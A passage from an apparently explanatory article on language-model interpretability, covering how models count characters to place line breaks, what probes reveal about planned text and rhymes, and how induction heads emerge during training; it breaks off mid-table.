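An ideal predictor would add up the probabilities of all the words too long to fit on the line and assign the total to the line break. Claude doesn't seem to do this. Its predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from its predictions for the same text without line breaks, and not only in the probability of a line break.

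Claude also has features that represent how much space was left when a line ended. These help it predict the first word of the next line, because a word short enough to fit would have gone on the line above. If the width is 60 and a line ends at 54 characters, the next word must have at least 6 letters, so it could be "repeat" but not "check".

### Changing the count inside the model

To test their account, the researchers first removed the directions in the hidden states that represent the character count. The loss rose substantially only when the next token was a line break, so the model needs these directions to predict line breaks but not most other tokens.

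The researchers then changed Claude's character count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average hidden state for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. Without changing the text, they could control whether Claude predicted a line break by changing only the six dimensions of the curve. Changing the estimate of the characters left had a similar effect.

These experiments show that the count affects the prediction, but they don't change the stored width, which is the quantity that depends on earlier lines.

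### Character sequences that cause miscounting

Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a changed section in a git diff (a list of changes to code). In a diff, it can make sense to start counting there instead of at the line break.

When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, keeping the line length the same, the heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break. This disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt. The researchers then tried 180 two-character sequences. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely token. The few that greatly disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower the probability of a line break more.

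Another test asked Claude which of two pieces of text was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one could change Claude's answer, but if the part after "@@" was still longer than the other text, Claude correctly chose the other text. This suggests that Claude measured from "@@" rather than from the start of the line. The cue is therefore the distance from whatever the heads treat as the start of a line. In ordinary prose this is nearly always a line break, so tests on prose alone would not have revealed the difference.

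### What open models have in common

Claude's weights aren't public, so other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in models with public weights. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. They measured how often models predicted the line breaks, and they trained linear probes to read the character count from each layer.

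| Model | Line breaks predicted | Layer with the best probe | R² of that probe | Variation in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |
| Pythia 160M | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not reported | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% (all sizes) | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |

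The last column shows how much of the variation among the average hidden states for different counts lies in three dimensions. Models with good probe results had smooth curves similar to Claude's, but the count was usually clearest in later layers, and three dimensions rather than six captured most of the curve.

Size doesn't explain which models predict line breaks well. The largest GPT-2 model scored 20%, while the much smaller Pythia 410M scored 64%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the difference comes from how much wrapped text was in the training data, though they didn't test this. Even with the exact width, a model would make some mistakes because it can't always predict the next word.

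The probe results also don't match performance closely. The two Pythia models had similar probe results, but one predicted nearly twice as many line breaks as the other. The model that predicted more may have been better at estimating the width, guessing the next word or combining the three quantities. The Gemma 3 models predicted line breaks well despite the 4B version's poor probe result. A linear probe detects a quantity that increases along a straight line, so it can miss information that lies on a curve.

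Sinii and Balagansky also examined individual features, using dictionaries that other researchers had trained. Many of the features were active only over part of the line. One in Llama was most active near the 62nd character, and one in Gemma 2 near the 69th. But the automatic labels, which a language model generates from texts where a feature is active, often sounded plausible but missed the feature's role in tracking position. Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem when they read such texts themselves. They found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and understood how they differed only after testing them on text wrapped at known widths.

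In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of coil at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the coil's three dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. This supports the claim that Llama uses the count.

Todd and colleagues then tried to improve the model's line breaks, which were off by an average of 13.5 characters across widths up to 300. Training on correct line breaks reduced the error to 4.6 characters. Training the model only to make its coil more regular, without scoring its predictions, reduced the error to 7.3.

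Two results suggest that most of the original errors came from something other than a poor count. Training on line breaks barely changed the coil, and when the researchers copied the improved coil from either trained model into the original one, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Both kinds of training must also have improved other parts of the computation.

### Countdowns in other kinds of text

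*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B. When the model has to write a sentence with a given number of words, three attention heads in one layer compare the current position with the target length. Their combined output is strongest just before the target.

The same heads work when the prompt doesn't state a length. In one experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length, each between backticks, and the start of a third. The model predicted that the third string would end at about the same length. The researchers then replaced the hidden states at the closing backticks of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings. The model predicted an ending close to the shorter length, although the strings in the text hadn't changed. This experiment is close to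 the test of the stored width that the line-break study lacks, but it used a different model and task.

The heads' queries and keys also lie on matching curves, as in Claude. To find other uses, Dunefsky and colleagues searched 10,000 samples of ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled a countdown. They found examples near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells padded to equal width. They selected these examples by hand and didn't test whether the model needed the heads there, so the range of uses is less certain than the mechanism.

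It is also unclear whether models number lists in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude for the row and column numbers of tables, and the model represents these numbers along curves like those for character counts. Similar features could help a model predict the "3" in the bridge report's last heading, but the study didn't test this.

### Closing quotes and brackets

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This leaves so few connections that researchers can trace some behaviours completely.

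Python strings can start with a single or double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. One model chooses the closing mark with 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a single neuron or channel and an edge is a single weight. An early feed-forward network produces two signals at the opening mark, one indicating that it is a quotation mark and the other indicating which kind. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position, where it determines the closing mark.

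Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average is a poor measure of nesting because it also depends on the length of the text. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.20 over 10 tokens but 0.05 over 40, which is lower than the 0.10 for a simple list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens.

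Gao and colleagues used this to predict two mistakes. They expected the model to close a simple list with two brackets if a comment before it contained extra opening brackets, and to close a very long nested list with only one. The full model made both mistakes, not just the isolated circuit. The cue is therefore the density of opening brackets, which usually correlates with nesting in short lists.

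The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so this method isn't practical for large chatbots. The circuits might also result from the unusual training. But ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that they also rely on something like the average.

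## Probes that read upcoming text from the model's internal state

A hidden state can contain information about text that the model hasn't written yet. When a model continues the bridge report after the list in section 2, for example, the hidden state at the paragraph break might already indicate that recommendations come next. A cue on page 1 could then affect a whole later paragraph through the state at one position. Researchers look for such information with probes, which others have used to read a line's character count or to detect a repeated chunk in a sequence.

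### Training and checking a probe

A probe is a small predictor trained on hidden states while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Most probes are linear. To predict a number, such as how many tokens a response will have, a linear probe calculates

$$\hat{r} = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ has one weight for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers run the model on many texts, save the hidden states at the chosen positions, and record the true value for each. They choose the $w$ and $b$ that give the smallest squared error, then test the probe on other texts. A probe that predicts a word has a separate list of weights for every token in the vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities with a softmax.

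A probe's error means little without something to compare it with. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the length of a model's response. The table shows their checks for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Predictor | Average error, total length before the response starts | Average error, tokens remaining at each point |
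|---|---|---|
| The same number every time (the median) | 58.7 tokens | 70.2 tokens |
| Length and words of the prompt | 50.5 tokens | – |
| Probe trained on shuffled lengths | – | 66.5–67.6 tokens |
| Probe | 42.3 tokens | 34.5 tokens |

The second row is a baseline that uses only surface features of the prompt text. It achieves half of the probe's improvement over the median. Much of what the probe finds is therefore fairly obvious from the question.

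The third row tests whether the probe could do well by chance. The probe reads the states from all layers at once, about 135,000 numbers for each token, so it could easily fit chance patterns. For the shuffled version, the researchers paired each hidden state with the wrong length during training. The error was almost as high as for the median, so the real probe's accuracy must come from an actual link between states and lengths.

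Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the model's internal state contains the information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, though the task requires no planning. If an attention head copies a word to the end of a line, a probe there can detect the word even if no later step uses the copy.

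### The length of a response

Merzouk and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on up to seven sets of prompts. Before the response started, the probe was more accurate than the median for every combination of model and prompt set. It did best when Llama had to count down from a given number to zero, with an average error of 5.27 tokens, compared with 150.18 for the median.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt alone determines the length of a countdown. The training and test sets also both contain every starting number from 0 to 300, so the probe had already seen the test prompts. On questions in ordinary language, where the test prompts were new, the probe's error was 57 to 88% of the error from predicting the median. Some of that error is unavoidable because the models' output is partly random. When Llama answered each GSM8K question ten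 times, the length of a typical answer differed from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens, not much less than the probe's error of 42.

Probes trained on counting tasks failed to beat the median on ordinary questions in all 22 attempts. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the median on other sets of prompts in 29 of 44 cases. The counting probes were therefore not reading a general measure of response length.

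The estimate also changes as the model writes. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and prompts, a probe that reads every new hidden state was more accurate, by over one token, than a countdown from the estimate made before the response began. The later states must therefore contain information that the earlier estimate lacked.

One of the largest changes in the probe's estimate of the remaining length occurs when a model writes "Wait", usually because it is about to correct itself. Qwen3 4B wrote "Wait" 55 times in its answers to the GSM8K test questions. The estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at those points, while at comparable positions it fell by 0.7. The model's internal state may have reflected that more work remained. But the probe's input includes the embedding of the current token, so the probe could have learned that answers containing "Wait" tend to be long. The researchers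 acknowledge that their test can't distinguish these explanations.

They then used the probe's weights to change the model's behaviour, a technique known as steering. At every position, they replaced the hidden state in one layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $w$ is the part of the probe's weights that applies to that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. In layer 24 of Llama, changing $\alpha$ from −8 to 8 increased the average answer from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. The effect was much less orderly in the other two layers they tried. In layer 8, a push that should have lengthened the answers shortened them.

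Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for these results. Steering in this direction can change the length, but that doesn't show that the model normally uses the estimate. They also didn't test steering by the same amount in random directions, which might change the length too.

### Heads that count down to a requested length

The evidence of use is better when the prompt asks for a particular length. Dunefsky and colleagues found their three countdown heads by giving Llama 3.1 70B prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". For requests of up to 10 words, nearly all the sentences were exactly the right length. For requests of 24 words, the median error was still less than four words.

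The researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in the requested length to find where the model stores it. Suppose the model's 10-word and 14-word sentences start with the same nine words. The researchers would stop the longer sentence after the ninth word and replace the hidden state at "-word" in its prompt with the one from the 10-word prompt. If the logit of "telescope", the tenth word of the shorter sentence, rose sharply, the model was ready to end the sentence early. The replacement had this effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 and almost none in later layers, which suggests that later positions read the length in layer 18.

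All three countdown heads are in that layer. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end. The model stores a requested length in much the same way as one it infers from earlier strings in the text. When the researchers matched each length in one kind of prompt to the length with the most similar keys in another kind, the matches fell close to a straight line.

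These experiments show that the model uses a stored length to determine when to stop. The length comes from the prompt or from earlier strings, so it is a cue in the context rather than a length the model itself set for its future text.

### What a paragraph break contains

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the next paragraph from the hidden states at the paragraph break before it. They used two methods on text written by Llama 3.2 3B. The first inserts the saved states into a second run of the model, at a paragraph break with no text before it, and lets the model generate text from there. The second trains a linear map from the hidden states to a vector that represents the meaning of the next paragraph, and a separate decoder turns this vector into text.

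They compared the results with the paragraph the model had actually written, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. As a baseline, they also gave the model the first few tokens of the real paragraph without any of the earlier text.

| How the paragraph was produced | Similarity to the real one |
|---|---|
| From an empty prompt | 0.20 |
| From the hidden states, inserted into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
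| From the first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| From the hidden states, through the linear map | 0.55 |
| From the full context, written a second time | 0.82 |

The hidden states at the break were therefore about as informative as five tokens of the paragraph, and they mostly revealed its subject. A language model graded 76% of the paragraphs from the linear map as being in at least a related field, but only 3% as sharing moderately detailed facts with the original. For paragraphs from an empty prompt, 4% were in at least a related field. In one example, the real paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, and the decoded one a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne.

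Consecutive paragraphs usually share a subject, so the probe might be reading the topic of the document so far rather than anything specific to the next paragraph. The five-token comparison doesn't rule this out, because it leaves out the earlier text. A better baseline would predict the next paragraph from the previous one.

Another experiment in the paper avoids this problem by changing the subject at the break. Pochinkov and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B and 20 pairs of unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by ancient Mayan architecture. They inserted the hidden states from single tokens near the break into an empty prompt and measured how similar the resulting text was to the second paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 for tokens before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

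The jump at the break suggests that the model gathers information about the new topic there. The later rise is less interesting, since the model has already started writing about the topic by then. The low score before the break is hard to interpret because a state from the middle of a sentence mostly leads the model to finish that sentence, which could hide weaker information about the next paragraph.

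A paragraph break may prompt the model to look up the next topic. When the researchers replaced a token five places before the real break with a paragraph break, the similarity there was 0.45, far above the usual level before a break. An extra break five places after the real one gave only 0.31. Results varied a lot from token to token, and the researchers conclude that an inserted break only sometimes has this effect.

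In a related experiment, the prompt specified the new topic instead of leaving it to the model. It asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house, then one about either monster trucks or polycystic kidney disease. At the break between the paragraphs, the researchers combined hidden states from the two versions, taking some layers from each. The layers about 60 to 80% of the way through the network had the most influence on the second paragraph. Since the prompt named both topics, the model only had to retrieve the second one at the right time. The result is still useful evidence about long documents because it shows that an instruction from much earlier can take effect at a paragraph break.

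Whole documents were harder to decode than paragraphs. The researchers trained a linear map to predict an outline of the response from the hidden states just after the prompt. About 54% of the decoded outlines at least moderately matched the real subject. Only 24% shared even minimal details with the original, compared with more than half of the decoded paragraphs. For example, an outline about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, was decoded as one about small dinosaurs. The prompts usually gave a title and a list of topics, so even the matching subjects may come from the prompt.

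### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

The best-known evidence that a language model plans ahead comes from rhyming poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model could write a rhyming line that ends in "rabbit". It could improvise, choosing each word as it comes and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads to it.

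Lindsey and colleagues found signs of planning in an attribution graph. At the line break before the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model changed the earlier words in the line to suit "habit". This intervention had an effect at the line break but not at the tokens around it. In another poem, which would normally have ended in "night", adding a feature for "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

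These interventions are much stronger evidence than a probe would be. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed the features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

Based on these observations, Hanna and Ameisen defined planning by two requirements, both of which must be met. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose words that lead up to that word.

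To predict "a" or "an" correctly, a model has to anticipate the word that follows. Researchers found evidence of this in Qwen3 14B. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. Features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always predicted the more common "a". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that a probe applied just before the article had the following word among its top five guesses in about 90% of cases.

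The Qwen3 models seldom planned whole lines of poetry. Near the end of the second line, they attended to the end of the first line and retrieved the sound that the last word had to match. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for this sound at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model used the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The researchers then removed the last word from the lines generated with and without this change. The changed lines were no easier to complete with the new rhyme than the original ones, so the model showed forward planning but no clear backward planning, which would involve building the line around the rhyme. Larger models sometimes prepared short phrases, such as "in the night".

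Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested more models and compared what probes could read with what the models used. They trained probes on the hidden state at the line break to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, these probes did clearly better than probes on the first word of the new line. Ma and Rui then replaced hidden states with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. For example, replacing the state at "fright" with the one at "fear" could change the ending to "someone would appear". The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when they replaced the states in all layers.

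| Model | State replaced at the last word of the first line | State replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. A probe could also read that information there in the other models, at least in the larger versions, but these models hardly used it and instead drew on the rhyming word itself.

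In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads passed between the two positions produced the new rhyme in 57% of cases, compared with 63% when the researchers replaced the whole state in the best single layer. No head had a measurable effect on its own. The study used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between this model and the others is very large.

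Size alone can't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma 3 27B. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in smaller models. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was also active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, and steering at the break could change the rhyme. Neither was true of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Looking ahead in ordinary text

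A rhyme restricts a word that comes several tokens later, but most prose has no such restriction, so Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text. These probes became steadily less accurate the further ahead they predicted. Eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a predictor that always guesses the most frequent words. In the couplets, the rhyming word was also about eight tokens away on average, yet the probes at the line break predicted it far better.

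The evidence from ordinary text is limited. For Qwen3 32B, a probe that covers the whole vocabulary has about 780 million weights, and Ma and Rui trained it on only 1,000 passages, or roughly 100,000 tokens. More training text might have revealed a faint signal. The test also required the probe to predict the exact word. In the bridge report, a hidden state might indicate that the next sentence will recommend repairs without indicating whether its eighth word will be "rock" or "around". The ParaScopes results are compatible with this one because a probe can read the general subject of upcoming text without being able to predict the exact words.

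Results from probes on models' written reasoning are also inconclusive. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that a probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two steps, but accuracy then dropped. Near the start of the reasoning, estimates of its total length were unreliable for tasks without a fixed solution procedure, such as common-sense questions.

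A model's hidden states may contain information about text further ahead on some tasks than on others. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes because their scores depend on the probe's power and the amount of data it gets. They instead compressed groups of hidden states into short codes and measured the mutual information between the prompt's codes and those for each later token. In small models trained on an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In models trained to find a path through a network of points, it stayed high for later steps. For short paths, the prompt's states contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first.

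This may mean that the models worked backwards from the goal, as a person might, or that the later point is easier to determine from the list of connections because it is next to the goal. Mutual information has the same limitation as a probe, because it doesn't show that the model uses what the two codes share.

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as planning. Pochinkov and colleagues say that a model plans a paragraph if the paragraph's content can be read from its internal state before the model writes it, while Hanna and Ameisen require the information to shape both the planned word and the words before it. A model could easily meet only the first standard. Evidence so far suggests that some models plan in tasks where planning helps, such as choosing "an" or completing a couplet, but there is little evidence that they plan far ahead in ordinary prose.

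### Prepared for later or a by-product

There are two common explanations for why a hidden state contains information about later text, which Wu, Morris and Levine named in 2024. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at a later position. With "breadcrumbs", the information helps with the current prediction and happens to be informative about later ones too. When a model reads "loose" in the bridge report, for example, a representation of damage to a pier helps it predict "stones". The same representation makes "scour" more likely a few lines later, even if the model computed nothing specifically for that later prediction.

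Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, tested how much preparation matters by training small models on children's stories with either normal or "myopic" training. In normal training, an error on a late token can change how the model computes the hidden states at earlier positions. Myopic training blocked this influence. Later positions could still attend to earlier ones, but training did not reward the model for storing information there for later use. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for the normal ones, so their perplexity was about twice as high.

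Preparation is therefore important, but the model can store information for later use without forecasting upcoming text. The previous-token head's record at the first "Valdrin" may not help predict the next word, but the induction head needs that record when "Teresa" appears again. The myopic models failed on a toy task that needs a similar two-step circuit, but probes for parts of speech suggest that they learned simple grammar about as well as normal models.

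Rofin and colleagues also describe a third possibility. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation useful in one place also runs where it isn't needed. The character count in wrapped text may be an example. Models track it throughout a line, though it matters mainly near the end. A probe in the middle of the line would find the count even if nothing there used it.

To compare the explanations in a larger model, the researchers removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B and measured how much each removal changed the predictive distribution at later positions. If $d_j$ is the change in the prediction of token $j$ after they remove a feature at position $i$, the ratio is

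$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A feature that changes the next prediction by 0.10 nats and all later ones by a total of 0.02 has a $Q$ of 0.2, so it mostly affects the next prediction. One with changes of 0.01 and 0.20 has a $Q$ of 20 and mostly affects later ones. Features with a very high or very low $Q$ were more often related to code and other formal text. This makes sense for high values, since an opening bracket may matter little for predicting the next token but a lot for predicting the closing bracket.

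The researchers then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The maps relied more on features with a low $Q$. Features with a high $Q$ should have been the most useful if the model stored forecasts for later use, so this result supports the by-product explanation for most short-range look-ahead in ordinary text.

The result from Gemma 2 2B doesn't rule out that models prepare for upcoming text in special cases. It averages over many features, so it could easily miss a mechanism that operates only in rhyming couplets. Gemma 2 2B is also much smaller than Gemma 3 27B, where Ma and Rui found such a mechanism. Replacing the larger model's internal state at the line break changed a rhyme several words later, so later positions must have used information from that state.

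## How training puts responses to cues into the weights

A model's weights start out as random numbers, so an untrained model can't make sensible use of a heading or a repeated name. The training text has no labels showing which earlier words matter. But latent variables such as topic and genre affect both the early and later parts of a document, so the early text is evidence about the later text. A model can therefore lower its loss by learning to respond to cues.

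### Inferring the kind of document

Suppose that one text in five is a recipe. Before a model has read anything, the odds that a new text is a recipe are 1 to 4. The first line turns out to be "Serves four", which is 20 times likelier in recipes than in other texts. Bayes' rule multiplies the two numbers:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 20 = \frac{5}{1}$$

The odds are now 5 to 1, so the probability that the text is a recipe has risen from 20% to 83%. If the second line is three times as likely in recipes as in other text, even after accounting for the first line, the odds rise to 15 to 1. Many weak cues can add up to near certainty.

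Inferring that a text is probably a recipe changes the model's predictions of later words. Suppose the next word is "simmer" with probability 0.01 in recipes and 0.0001 in other texts. Averaging over the two possibilities, the model gives "simmer" a probability of 0.0021 before reading the first line and 0.0084 after. If the next word is "simmer", the loss on it falls from 6.2 to 4.8 nats.

The odds of 1 to 4 (the prior) and the factor of 20 (a ratio of likelihoods) describe texts in general, so the model has to learn them in training and store them in its weights. The context supplies only the line. A model trained only on cookbooks could not use the same line to infer the kind of document.

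In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed an explanation of how a model can pick up a task from a few solved examples. In their theory, every training document has a hidden concept, which a model must infer to continue the document coherently. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, and the model infers it in the same way. They proved that this can work even though a list of solved examples looks unlike the training documents. The proof assumes that text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes from token to token and determines which tokens are likely. On a small artificial dataset of such text, both transformers and an older type of recurrent network learned from examples in the prompt, so the ability doesn't depend on attention.

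Later theories similarly distinguish what a model learns in training from what it infers from the context. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a model that learns a set of concepts in training, some of which the prompt then makes more probable than others. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), the model must infer from the context how much each earlier token matters.

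The weights have to hold a lot because a single document is too short to learn a language from. Kong and colleagues point out that a sequence of $r$ tokens appears on average $T/W^r$ times in a document of $T$ tokens, where $W$ is the size of the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 900 million possible pairs. The average pair would appear about 0.0001 times in a document of 100,000 tokens, so a model couldn't learn what usually follows each pair from the document alone.

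### Testing what the weights hold

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences for which they could calculate the best possible predictions. Each sequence came from a source with newly drawn settings $\theta$. Training therefore couldn't reveal the settings of the next sequence, only the kinds of source that exist and how common each setting is. The best predictor that knows these two things averages over the possible settings:

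$$Q(b \mid x) = \int P_\theta(b \mid x)\, \pi(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta$$

Here $x$ is the sequence so far, $P_\theta(b \mid x)$ is the probability that the next token is $b$ under the settings $\theta$, and $\pi(\theta \mid x)$ is the probability of those settings given $x$. No other predictor has a lower average loss on such sequences.

The simplest test used tosses of biased coins. One model trained on coins that came up heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with every possible bias. After seven heads in ten tosses, the ideal prediction for another head is 0.80 for the first model and 0.67 for the second. Feder and Urbanke tested both models on the same sequences from 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 predictions, the first model's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, almost exactly the 2.290-bit gap between the two ideal predictors. Since the inputs were identical,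 the difference had to come from the models' weights.

Another test measured predictions after a token's first appearance, when the sequence contains no example of what follows it. In one family of sources, some tokens were more likely than others to come next, whatever the current token was, and this ranking changed from sequence to sequence. A model could infer the ranking from the rest of the sequence. In one setting with 64 tokens of context, a model trained on this family did 0.793 bits better than a uniform guess. A second family had no such shared ranking, and the trained model gained less than 0.0005 bits. The models thus used the other tokens only where those tokens had been informative in training.

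Matching the ideal loss doesn't prove that a model calculates probabilities in this way. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) examined the internals of models with only 4,051 weights. The training sequences consisted of groups of three symbols in random order, one for a cause and two for its effects. The cause had two possible values, and each effect matched it with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 that the cause has the same value, two effects that agree give 16 to 1, and two that disagree cancel out.

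The researchers used three sets of symbols and, for one set, never trained the models to predict the cause after both effects. The models' error on these predictions was about ten times their overall error, but still far below that of a random baseline. The hidden states contained a value representing the evidence about the cause, and changing this value changed the predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The models had apparently learned a general way of adding up evidence, though only for a very simple problem.

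### How copying heads form

Copying is also a learned response, and it appears abruptly. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text and measured how strongly each attention head behaved like an induction head. The best head's score stayed low at first and then climbed steeply. The number of updates to the weights before the climb was approximately

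$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in each update and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference. Predictions based on this formula had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed results, which included existing models with up to 7 billion weights.

Training with a longer context makes copying appear after fewer updates but more training text. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, induction heads, which do this copying, should appear after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context length reduces this to about 1,800 updates but raises the total to about 60 million tokens, because each update uses twice as much text.

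Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found a much stronger delay in a simplified transformer. They trained the model to read $N$ pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and predict its label. The researchers proved that the training time until an induction head forms is proportional to $N^2$ when $N$ is large, so the head takes four times as long to form when the number of pairs doubles.

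Three parts of the mechanism form in the reverse of the order in which the model uses them:

1. The output layer learns to use whatever the attention heads retrieve. At first this is an average over the whole context, in which the right label has a weight of only about $1/N$.
2. The second attention layer learns to match the repeated item. It relies on an equally weak signal from the untrained first layer, so progress is slow.
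3. The first layer learns to attend to the previous token. With the other two parts in place, each improvement here reduces the loss a lot, so this step is fast.

The two results are compatible. In their proof, Muşat and colleagues calculate each update from all possible training data, so a longer context brings no extra data and only makes the right label harder to find. Aoyama and colleagues note that in real training, a longer context also means more tokens per update and more repeated pairs. The proof also simplifies training in other ways, such as starting all the weights at zero and always taking the repeated item from the last pair.

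The content of the training text matters as well as its length. In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained models to classify images from a few labelled examples. The models learned more from the context, and relied less on associations stored in their weights, when the data was bursty, meaning that similar items came in clusters. Names in documents are bursty too. "Valdrin" is very rare in general but common in the bridge report, so looking for it in the earlier text helps a model predict it. Muşat and colleagues suggest that clusters also speed up learning by bringing matching items closer together, as a shorter context would.

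Aoyama and colleagues found that repetition helps induction heads form only if it is reliable. They generated training text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and controlled the frequency and reliability of repetition. Frequency was the share of tokens that had already appeared with some other token after them, and reliability was how often the same token followed again. Induction heads formed when frequency was 10% and reliability was 90%, but not when the figures were reversed, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. In the bridge report, "the" appears often but is followed by different words, while "Teresa" is a reliable guide to the next word.

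### A copying pattern may not matter much

A head that attends in the right pattern isn't necessarily important to the model. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of three sizes on ordinary text, with and without added snippets meant to train copying. In each snippet, a sequence of 20 random tokens appeared twice in a row. The snippets were common early in training and gradually disappeared. The number of weight updates was the same with and without them.

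The researchers then removed the top 2% of heads in each layer by induction score, or the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on 19 short tasks, such as choosing an item from a list.

| Weights | Training text | Top induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | Ordinary only | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13 billion | With snippets | −4.9% | +7.3% |
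| 0.5 billion | Ordinary only | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5 billion | With snippets | −10.3% | +3.8% |
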